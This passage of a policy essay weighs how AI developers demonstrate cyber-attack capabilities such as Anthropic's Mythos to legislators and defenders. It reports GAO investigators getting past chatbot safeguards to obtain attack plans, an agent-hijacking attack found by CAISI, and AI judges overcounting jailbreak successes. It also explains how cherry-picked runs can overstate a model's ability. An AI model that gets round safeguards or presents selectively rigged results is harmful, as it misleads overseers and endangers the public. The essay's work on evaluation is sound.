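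A written briefing can also leak, and it is easier to copy than what people remember from a live session. Legislators who attend one will mostly remember a general impression and few technical details. The greater risks in a live session are probably recordings, the working exploit on the presenter's machine, and any expert in the room who can reconstruct the method from what appears on the screen.

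Saying nothing also has risks. Bostrom warns that clumsy secrecy often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a memoir he calls rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Forbidding any discussion of a session that everyone knows about could have a similar effect.

### When the audience is more frightened than informed

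Bostrom also describes an evocation hazard, in which a vivid presentation triggers mental processes that a dry account of the same facts would not. A demonstration's vividness can therefore mislead people as well as persuade them.

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a New York Times columnist worried that children might accidentally blow up the power grid. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, contrasts this worry with the conditions of Anthropic's test, which made the model's task much easier than a real attack. The testers had turned off sandboxing, a protection that confines a program so that a flaw in it cannot endanger the whole computer.

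Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser had a similar limit. Understanding AI reports that Mythos produced a successful exploit 72% of the time, against less than 1% for the previous best Claude model. But Anthropic tested only one of Firefox's several layers of defence, and the exploits would not have let a website take over a user's computer. The improvement between the two models was real and large, but someone who remembers only the 72% will overestimate the immediate danger.

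A presenter can say before the run which defences are missing, and repeat it at the end. This informs the audience better, though it makes the session less exciting. Listeners may still forget the caveat. Accounts of Mythos and the classified systems dropped most of their caveats within a few weeks.

### What a government may want to keep secret

Some officials may see the attack as useful to their own side. A flaw that would let the NSA into a foreign bank helps the agency more if nobody demonstrates or fixes it.

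Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal*, study when states reveal clandestine military capabilities, which they define as those that depend on a weakness the adversary could fix after learning of it. An exploit may stop working altogether once the adversary has seen it, whereas a new tank still works. They argue that a state can't impress rivals with a capability it keeps secret, but that if it reveals the capability, a rival may repair the weakness it depends on.

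Most earlier scholars thought that states had few reasons to reveal such capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal* qualifies this view for long peacetime rivalries. In a podcast by International Security (2021), the journal that published the article, Long explained why peacetime is different. In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, revealing a secret may make the rival back down, but the rival can then fix the weakness and return two years later. In peacetime, the state has more time to turn the impression made by revealing a capability into lasting political gains, for instance by persuading the rival that it cannot keep up.

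Two conditions then matter most: whether the state has other ways of doing the same thing, and how quickly the adversary could respond.

| | Adversary could fix the weakness quickly | Adversary would need a long time |
|---|---|---|
| State has no substitute | Conceal | Mixed case |
| State has substitutes | Mixed case | Reveal |

Green and Long tested this on American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States could track them, which gave it warning of a major war that few other sources could match, but it expected the Soviets to find a remedy easily. It kept the ability secret until the spy John Walker and his associates revealed it to the Soviets, who then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the Americans had regained some of the ability. They now believed that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines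 even if they knew why they needed them, so naval chiefs discussed the subject openly, including before Congress. Green and Long chose this case themselves, and one case cannot prove a general rule, but the change over time fits their account.

Green and Long treat the adversary's repair as the drawback of revealing a secret, but a developer that wants to help defenders shows a bank its flaw so that the bank will repair it. The developer should first report valuable flaws that are easy to fix, which are the ones an army would guard most closely. A flaw in the controls of an old water plant might take years to fix. An army could reveal such a flaw in an enemy's plant and lose little, but a developer that shows it to a wide audience gives attackers years to use it.

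In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020), a professor at the US Naval War College, criticized Green and Long for using "capability" to mean both a weapon and the ability to do something with it. He suggested that a state could reveal the ability while hiding the technical data. The two are easy to separate with AI, because patching one flaw leaves the model's skill at finding others intact. The developer can demonstrate that skill on an old flaw and disclose new ones only to the people who must fix them.

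Green and Long offer deception as a related option. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how they worked. A developer doesn't have this option with a congressional committee. It can refuse to explain the mechanism, but misleading legislators who are deciding how to regulate it would defeat the purpose of the session.

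Green and Long's framework also centres on a single adversary, but AI developers have many. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debated the risk that a technology spreads further once a state has revealed it. That risk seems greater for software than for submarines, because groups without a navy can also try to copy a model's success.

### The charge of marketing

A company that frightens its audience with what its product can do also tells them that the product is powerful. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, several prominent people accused Anthropic of doing this on purpose.

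Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was the bluntest critic. He compared Anthropic to someone who announces that he has built a bomb and is about to drop it on you, then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, which relays an interview covered by Business Insider, adds that he suspected some people of using fear to keep AI in a few hands. He also conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate and that developers would have to release very dangerous models differently.

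Altman was talking about his main competitor, and his own record is mixed. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* reports that he said "We face existential risk" in 2023. By September 2026, OpenAI was itself restricting Astra's most advanced hacking functions. He also left out of his comparison the credits Anthropic gave away, though the company charged five times as much for Mythos as for its previous best model, Opus 4.6.

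Marcus wrote that he felt "we were played". He objected to the missing sandboxing, and argued that freely available models, in a simplified set-up, could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. Yet he also called the demonstration proof that governments and engineers needed to get their house in order, which is roughly what a sincere presenter would have wanted him to conclude.

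Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program used in a great many devices, has the best first-hand evidence. In May 2026 he concluded that the hype about Mythos had so far been mainly marketing, because he saw no sign that it found more, or more advanced, flaws than earlier tools had. In November, his *curl on OSS-Scanner* described the results of a free Anthropic scanning service that had reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. His team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not even bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and the change it recommended would have created the flaw it described.

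Those results show how much a product's performance for a maintainer can differ from what its announcement describes. They don't establish what Mythos can do, because Stenberg did not know which model the service used. Curl is also an unusually well-examined program, so a scanner that finds little there might find a lot in a clinic's records system. Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, though most were not security problems.

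Academics were more measured. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else" and that many of his colleagues saw roughly what they had expected. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that both men still considered Mythos a significant advance. Swire's point about incentives also applies to security vendors and corporate security chiefs, who have good reasons to stress the worst case.

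The charge has continued since the announcement. In October, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) applied it to companies' warnings about human extinction.

Anthropic may well have had both safety and commercial reasons for holding Mythos back, and the decision alone doesn't show how much each mattered. Its defenders can argue that a company that only wanted customers could have sold the model to everyone. But Anthropic may have given up less than it seemed. Understanding AI suggests that it probably lacked the computing power to serve Mythos widely, and that it may have wanted to keep a lead over competitors. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) adds that awe at the technology would help the company if it sold shares to the public, as it was rumoured to be planning.

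It is more useful to ask whether someone without a stake has checked the claim. The UK AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos and found that it succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, while no model before April 2025 could complete them. The institute also acknowledged that the model had faced almost no defences. The tests therefore confirm that the ability is real, but not how much damage it could do to a well-defended company. The Star also quotes David Sacks, an investor with a role in the Trump administration, as saying that the world had "no choice" but to take the threat seriously. His view is some evidence because he was not selling Anthropic's products, but it is weaker evidence than the institute's tests.

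A developer could avoid much of the suspicion by letting the institute, or another tester with nothing to sell, publish first and run the session. Anthropic might have reached the same officials this way with much less publicity.

Critics sometimes complain, conversely, that warnings from AI companies turn the public against AI. In remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced in August, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that the public viewed AI negatively but blamed a long-standing distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. If he is right, any audience that shares this distrust will be less inclined to believe a closed demonstration under a company's name, whatever it shows.

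### A worked comparison with a written briefing

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the arguments. Suppose a developer wants a committee to fund repairs at small water companies, and has to choose between a written briefing and a demonstration. Changing the committee's decision is worth 100 units, and a harmful leak does 500 units of damage.

| | Written briefing | Demonstration | Difference | Value of the difference |
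|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the decision changes | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 gained |
| Chance of a harmful leak | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.008 × 500 = 4 lost |

The demonstration scores 6 units higher than the briefing. The comparison uses only the differences between the two because the briefing would also have persuaded some people and might also have leaked. A developer who credited the demonstration with the full 0.30 would make it look three times as useful as it is.

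The gain of 10 would offset a rise of 0.02 in the chance of a leak, since 0.02 × 500 = 10. The demonstration therefore stops being worthwhile once its leak chance passes 0.002 + 0.02 = 0.022, which is only about one leak in 45 sessions. If the loss from a leak were 1,250 units instead of 500, the demonstration would just break even at the original leak chance of 0.01.

The calculation also assumes that every changed decision is a better one. Suppose instead that a frightened committee sometimes chooses badly, and that a bad choice does 100 units of harm. If 70% of the changed decisions are good, the average change is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 units. The gain falls to 0.10 × 40 = 4 units, which equals the expected harm from the extra leak risk. If the share of good decisions is any lower, the developer should send the briefing.

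Nobody knows the real values of these inputs. The worth of a changed decision depends on whether the operators make the repairs, and Aurora gives little reason to assume they will. The harm from a leak could range from almost nothing, for a flaw that everyone has patched, to a disaster at a hospital. The chance of a leak is the hardest to estimate, because few such sessions have been held and an attacker who learns something from one has no reason to announce it.

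The effect on decisions would be easier to study. A non-profit that already briefs dozens of offices could randomly choose half of them to receive a demonstration, give the rest a written briefing, and compare what the two groups do over the following months.

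## Choosing the audience and the form of access

A developer that decides a demonstration is worth the risk still has to choose who will see it and how much control they will have over the model. It should start by considering what each audience can decide. For example, legislators can fund repairs at small water companies but can't do the work themselves. The maintainer of a faulty program can fix it without watching an attack.

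### What each audience can decide, check and leak

| Audience | What it can decide | What it needs to see | What it can check | What it could leak or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Laws, budgets, oversight | Test conditions, failures, and a comparison with older tools | Little without a technical adviser | An alarming summary without the caveats |
| Intelligence agencies | Whether to use the model for defence, spying or both | Results on their own networks | Almost everything, in secret | Flaws they would rather keep than fix |
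| Civilian cyber agencies | Which warnings to send, and what operators should fix first | Which systems are at risk and how soon | A lot, if they have the model and the staff | Warnings detailed enough to help attackers |
| Infrastructure operators | What to repair or disconnect | A run against equipment like theirs | Whether they have the same weakness | Weaknesses they share with other operators |
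| Software maintainers | How to fix the flaw | The flaw and the steps to reproduce it | The whole claim about their own program | The flaw, before a fix exists |
| Independent evaluators | What to tell everyone else about the model | The model itself, for weeks, with safeguards lowered | Success rates, costs and limits | Working exploits and test methods |
| Foreign governments | Their own defences and regulation | The risk to their systems | A lot, if they have testers with access | Flaws in other countries' systems |
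| The press | What the public hears | Test conditions they may report | Published claims, with outside experts | Anything on the screen |

Maintainers and intelligence agencies hardly need a demonstration. A private report is more useful to a maintainer, and an intelligence agency can run the model itself. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies worked together on the tests that found flaws in classified systems, according to the official who spoke to the Associated Press. Cyber Command's chief AI officer told Sabin, in *Future of Cybersecurity*, that the command intends to use the strongest models it can get, whatever country they come from.

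Intelligence agencies can check more than any other audience, but they can publish less of what they find. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) points out that they could also use frontier models to speed up their own hacking. A developer should therefore report a new vulnerability to the software's maintainer before showing it to an intelligence agency, so that the agency's interest in using the flaw can't delay the repair.

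Putting different audiences in one room is usually a mistake. A water engineer needs to know which controller the model attacked and which setting let it in. A legislator has no use for that detail, and an attacker would want it. Two shorter sessions would serve both better and reveal the sensitive detail to fewer people.

### From a recording to full access

A recording reveals the least, because the presenter can cut anything dangerous beforehand. It is also the easiest form to make look good. Suppose a model breaks into a test system in one attempt out of ten. A presenter who films 20 independent attempts has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of recording at least one success, compared with 10% for a single live run. The presenter can make a recording much more credible by stating the number of attempts and giving the complete logs to someone the audience trusts.

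A live run prevents that kind of selection and lets viewers interrupt with questions, but the presenter can still rehearse on a chosen target. A live run also favours flaws that the model can exploit within an hour, which may not be the most serious ones.

The presenter loses much of this advantage if the audience chooses the tasks. A neutral tester could build ten copies of the clinic's login page, some with the flaw and some without, and let a committee pick three on the day. Including copies without the flaw lets everyone see when the model's report of a break-in is false. This form takes more preparation and will sometimes end in failure, which is partly why a success would be stronger evidence of the model's ability.

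In supervised use, the viewers give the instructions while staff watch and can stop the run. The April workshop for the House committee worked roughly like this, with members typing questions into altered models. Supervised use is a good way to show how little skill a user needs, but a beginner with ten minutes at the keyboard will not find a model's limits. An expert might, but might also get the model to do something the presenter had not planned for.

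Full access for testing gives outsiders time to correct early mistakes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) corrected one in 2025 while testing the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's team found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. After more analysis than a one-hour session would have allowed, the team combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the complete attack worked about half the time.

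CAISI was testing how well OpenAI's product resisted attack, but the same argument applies to testing how well a model attacks. For legislators, the best compromise is probably a live run on tasks they choose, conducted by a tester who already has full access and can also report the failures. Operators need results from their own systems more than they need a demonstration. For the press, a recording with a written statement of the test conditions is usually enough.

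### How Glasswing grew

Anthropic named 11 launch partners besides itself for Project Glasswing in April 2026: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. JPMorganChase was the only bank and the Linux Foundation the only non-profit. Anthropic did not name the other organisations it admitted.

Partners could use the model to scan their own code and open source programs, and to carry out authorised attacks on their own systems. After using up the free credits, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic asked them to share what they learned as far as they could, and promised to publish its own report within 90 days.

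By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, provided they first met its security requirements. The expansion added the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors, which the first group had barely covered. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and noted that Anthropic would not name the new organisations, so outsiders could not judge whether it had chosen well.

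Anthropic published its main criterion, which was to pick organisations whose code an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to share out a scarce and dangerous tool, because a fix in widely used software protects everyone who runs it. But a town's water company can never meet that standard on its own, so it has to rely on its suppliers to qualify and then install their updates.

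The programme was also tiny compared with the need. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to require the most advanced tools. Even if the figure were only 200,000, a programme with 200 members would reach one in a thousand.

In August, Anthropic tried to reach more defenders without giving them control of the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. The company therefore began building Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into security products that return only a particular result, such as a suggested patch. Users of these products can't ask the model for an exploit. The clinic could have its login page checked this way without anyone there giving Mythos instructions. Anthropic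 also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open source software.

The output, a list of flaws in a program, can still help an attacker who obtains it. Anthropic's scanner accepts only code that the customer owns, which should reduce this risk if the ownership check is reliable.

On 6 October, the company reorganised direct access into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

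| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

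Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Participants must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Those in the upper tiers must also attest to background checks and outbound network controls. All three tiers forbid extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

The tiers are a way of choosing an audience, since people must prove more about themselves to get more dangerous access. They also rely heavily on identity. AppSec Santa (2026), an independent security newsletter, describes a researcher whom an earlier version of the programme approved in the afternoon, after Claude had blocked their work that morning. Approval helped an honest researcher, but a thief who takes over an approved account gets the same privileges, so the rules on passwords and managed devices are as important as the vetting.

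### OpenAI's programmes and outside evaluators

OpenAI adopted selective access soon after Anthropic did, despite Altman's complaints about selling bomb shelters. On 30 April, it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders through its existing programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, according to AppSec Santa. In September, OpenAI said it would use another programme, Daybreak, to expand access to Astra and introduce less restrictive safeguards for cybersecurity work.

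Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also depend on whether a developer gives them access to its best model through these programmes. A company that relies on such access has a reason to praise the model and keep quiet about its faults. Glasswing partners are therefore a good source on the flaws they found in their own code, but a weaker one on whether Mythos deserves its reputation.

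Government evaluators have less reason to flatter a developer. They can repeat a task many times, compare several developers' models and tell legislators what a presenter left out. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos early, and both it and CAISI have voluntary agreements with OpenAI. The main weakness is that such agreements are voluntary, so a developer can choose what to share and when.

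Embedded evaluators could fill part of that gap. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Outsiders present during a model's development could see failed runs and early warnings that never appear in a demonstration. The value of these commitments depends on who picks and pays the evaluators, what they can access without asking permission, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

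Later that month, Trump and the leading AI companies signed an accord that covers internal controls and external audits. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and that a ten-person oversight committee was still under consideration. An auditor who visits periodically can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but an embedded evaluator has a better chance of noticing that the procedures miss something.

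### A war game and a covert test

Legislators can also learn about AI attacks without the developer present. In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, hosted members of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China for a closed-door war game, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*.

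The game began with a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027. The members, playing US officials, then learned that suspected Chinese hackers were attacking the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. An AI agent simulated the attacks, using public documents and academic research that the organisers had given it. According to a press release by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the members had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with private operators, and whether moving forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. Reporters received a summary of the scenario and then had to leave so that the members could speak freely.

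Legislators and officials would face these decisions in a crisis, and they can't practice making them by watching Mythos break into a bank. The game also needed no dangerous model or real vulnerability, so little could leak. But the designers decide how well the attacks work, so a player who is impressed by the AI's attacks has mostly learned what the designers believe. The committee wanted to examine what would happen if China had a model as good as Mythos, which assumes the capability instead of testing it.

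The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. Its investigators posed as ordinary users, without the four companies' knowledge. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a bombing and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). All four refused some requests or triggered other safeguards, but the investigators got past these and obtained usable information from each within 12 hours.

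GAO staff then checked the answers by consulting experts and visiting sites. They concluded that the plans were "largely viable", but also found mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps and an attack date that didn't match the targeted event.

The companies raised some fair objections. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside its remit. GAO also accepted that four tests were too few for statistical analysis or for ranking the products. OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, who drew on outside sources and their own experience when they assembled the plans. The tests therefore show that determined users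 could get past the safeguards, but they are much weaker evidence of uplift, the extra help an attacker gets compared with existing tools.

GAO published its findings on 18 November after "rigorous internal debate", its audit director, Kevin Walsh, told Cybernews in *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). The report leaves out the prompts and doesn't identify which chatbot gave which answers. That protects the public, but it also stops customers from seeing which company did worst. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that Hassan has since promised that one of the Senate homeland security committee's first hearings in the new Congress will cover AI risks.

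A covert test has a large advantage over any demonstration because the developer can't prepare for it. But investigators can only test what an ordinary customer can reach, so GAO could not have examined Mythos Preview this way. The tested products were also old by the time the results appeared. OpenAI said it had sent GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 of the responses and generally got more refusals, though nobody outside the company had verified this.

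### Who got Mythos and who had to wait

In April 2026, the NSA was using Mythos Preview and CISA was not, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA was using it even though it belongs to the Defense Department, which was in dispute with Anthropic. Infrastructure operators often look to CISA to learn which threats to deal with first, but CISA knew about the danger only from Anthropic's briefing and couldn't test for it.

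The reason for the difference is unclear. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million, but Axios could not establish whether this had slowed its request. Trump had also told all federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, which led to a legal dispute. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026) reports that one court permanently blocked a key designation of the company, while an appeals court upheld another that lets the Defense Department remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

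CISA received full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, about seven weeks after Axios' story. An official told Defense One that the White House had still not set clear rules for using it. Other agencies were also asking for the model and instructions, Kelley and DiMolfetta reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026). Officials discussed having CISA coordinate Mythos scans across the government, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). By July, CISA was using the model to look for bugs in government code, according to sources cited in Stanciuc's *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* (2026).

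The NSA's advantage was also less secure than it looked. In late June, parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. For a short time, then, CISA had full use of the older model while some NSA staff could not use its successor.

Bank regulators have less publicly documented access to Mythos Preview than the banks they supervise. JPMorganChase had access from the launch. The Treasury, which houses the regulator of national banks, was still negotiating for access two weeks later, and Defense One's June article on federal access doesn't mention the Treasury. Examiners can ask a bank what it found with the model, but without access themselves, they will struggle to tell whether the bank searched thoroughly enough.

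Allied countries got more access in June. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list of countries where new members were based, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. But a member in Germany might be a power company, so the list doesn't show that the German government got the model.

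The ban on foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came ten days after that expansion. The ban did not cover Mythos Preview, and the US government lifted it on 30 June, but allies had learned that Washington could cut off a defensive tool overnight. The US government also helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access, the most permissive tier, so a foreign grid operator that wants it has to satisfy both Anthropic and, in effect, the US government.

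OpenAI offered Australia technical support, credits for cyber defence and a taskforce on incident reporting after unauthorised access connected with a breach of Medicare statistics, according to ASPI. The company also apologised, including for its slow notification. The offer may help Australian defenders, but it came too late to prevent the breach.

Smaller operators have gained the most, at least in formal access. In May, infrastructure companies were still competing for access, Government Executive reported. Since October, a water company with a paid Claude plan has been able to apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in about two days. Anthropic says this tier suits most critical infrastructure operators. The water company still needs someone who can run the model, judge its findings and install fixes without interrupting the water supply. Many operators would once have turned to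 CISA for that help, but former officials and industry leaders fear that the agency no longer has the capacity to provide it, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

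## What a successful demonstration proves

A successful run shows that the model did the task at least once. A hospital deciding how quickly to repair its network would also want to know the model's success rate. That rate can be very low even when a demonstration succeeds, because a presenter who tries often enough will eventually get a success from a model that nearly always fails.

### How many attempts lie behind one success

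Suppose a model has the same chance p of succeeding on every attempt, and no attempt affects another. The chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

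A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would almost certainly fail in a single live run. Over 1,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one success that the presenter can show.

A model that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous, especially when its failures go unnoticed. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program can fail all week without setting off an alarm and needs only one success, while someone breaking into a live network may set one off on the first failure. One success in 1,000 attempts is therefore much more worrying in a search for flaws than in an intrusion.

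In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls and routers use, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold about 1,000 times for a total of less than $20,000, and the run that found the flaw cost less than $50. They warn that the $50 figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anyone repeating the discovery from scratch would have to budget for the whole search.

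The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, each cost at most $500 on average. A criminal gang could afford that, so the larger total for the search is hardly reassuring. A similar search of FFmpeg, the video library, took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

The scaffold told each copy of Mythos Preview to start from a different file, so the 1,000 runs don't show that the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the OpenBSD flaw. It might find the flaw every time it starts from the right file, or it might usually miss it even there. Running it 20 times on that file would help settle the question, but it would also be a very easy way to rig a demonstration. A presenter who already knew the right file could leave out the other 999 runs and show the audience a $50 discovery.

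### The 181 Firefox exploits

Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser comes closer to measuring a success rate. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two. Anthropic's model card for Mythos Preview lists 250 attempts, which accounts for the 72% success rate in press coverage.

In this test, neither model had to find a flaw. Opus 4.6 had already discovered crashes in Firefox 147, which Anthropic sorted into 50 categories. Mozilla had fixed the underlying flaws in the next version. The testers ran five attempts per category, each time telling the model to start from that category. It had to work out which crashes an attacker could use, then build an exploit that copied a secret file. The target was a stand-in for one part of the browser, without the browser's other defences.

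Almost all the successful runs used the same two flaws, whichever category the model had started from. When Anthropic removed the crashes from those two flaws and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

A listener who hears "181 working exploits" could easily imagine 181 holes in Firefox, but the model repeatedly exploited the same four flaws. That consistency is valuable to an attacker, but four flaws in one browser are a small sample for a legislator asking how much of the world's software is at risk.

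The comparison with Opus 4.6 is more reliable, because both models faced the same crashes under the same conditions. The improvement also looks less like a jump from zero when partial successes are included. *Firefox 147*, a transcription of the model card's results, reports that Opus 4.6 achieved at least partial control in 15.2% of attempts, compared with 84% for Mythos Preview.

### Anthropic's measurements in May 2026

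In May, Cheng and colleagues reported results on three benchmarks that covered far more targets. ExploitBench uses flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. ExploitGym adds flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and in many open source programs. SCONE-bench uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and measures how much simulated money the model steals.

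| Benchmark | Targets | Limits | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws | 300 turns; six attempts per flaw; defences on | Full control of V8 for 21 flaws | None for any other model on the same scaffold |
| ExploitGym | 898 known flaws | Two hours; defences off | 157 successes | 15 for Opus 4.6 |
| SCONE-bench | 12 contracts with recently reported exploits | Eight attempts per contract; local simulation | All 12 contracts, worth $35 million | About $20 million for the next-best model |

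In the ExploitBench result, a flaw counts as exploited if the model succeeded at least once in six attempts, three under each of two sets of prompts. A score of 21 out of 41 is therefore compatible with very different success rates per attempt. A model that exploited the same 21 flaws on every attempt and never the others would succeed in 51% of attempts. A model with an 11% chance on every attempt at every flaw would also exploit about 21 on average, since 1 − 0.89^6 is about 50%.

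Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym, or 17%, but the highest achievable score is well below 898. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports an estimate from the benchmark's designers that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws can lead to the required level of control. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the flaws that can. It captured the target's secret another 69 times by using a different flaw from the assigned one. The benchmark's main score excludes those successes, though they would be useful to an attacker.

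Dollar totals on SCONE-bench are the least useful of these figures for judging skill. A contract that held $10 million counts for a thousand times as much as one that held $10,000, even if both took the same effort to break. Most of the gap between Mythos Preview and its rivals arose because it was the only model to break every contract.

All of these flaws were already known, and ExploitBench even gives the model the patch that fixed each one. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that a patch guides attackers to the flaw it repairs. These benchmarks are therefore good evidence about attacks on a clinic that hasn't installed last month's update, and weaker evidence about attacks on a fully updated one.

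Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which is less of a concern because the scoring doesn't depend on its judgment. On ExploitBench, a program checks each level of control and repeats the strongest attacks with the computer's memory rearranged, so a lucky guess will not pass. The benchmark's designers also verified Anthropic's results. ExploitGym requires the model to retrieve a secret, but then uses another AI model to judge whether the first one exploited the intended flaw.

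Automated judges of that type can badly overcount successes. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) had small AI models attack the safeguards of larger ones with requests for dangerous instructions. An AI judge counted 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful. One of the researchers read the answers and found nothing harmful that a person could act on. The judge had often counted a neatly structured refusal as compliance. That researcher worked alone and kept no record of individual decisions, but two automated graders using a stricter published standard also gave much lower figures, about 5% and 12%. An audience should therefore ask who or what decided that a run had succeeded.

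### Ten attempts on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company's network. It has about 20 computers in four sections, and the attacker must complete 32 steps to steal protected data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished in six of ten.

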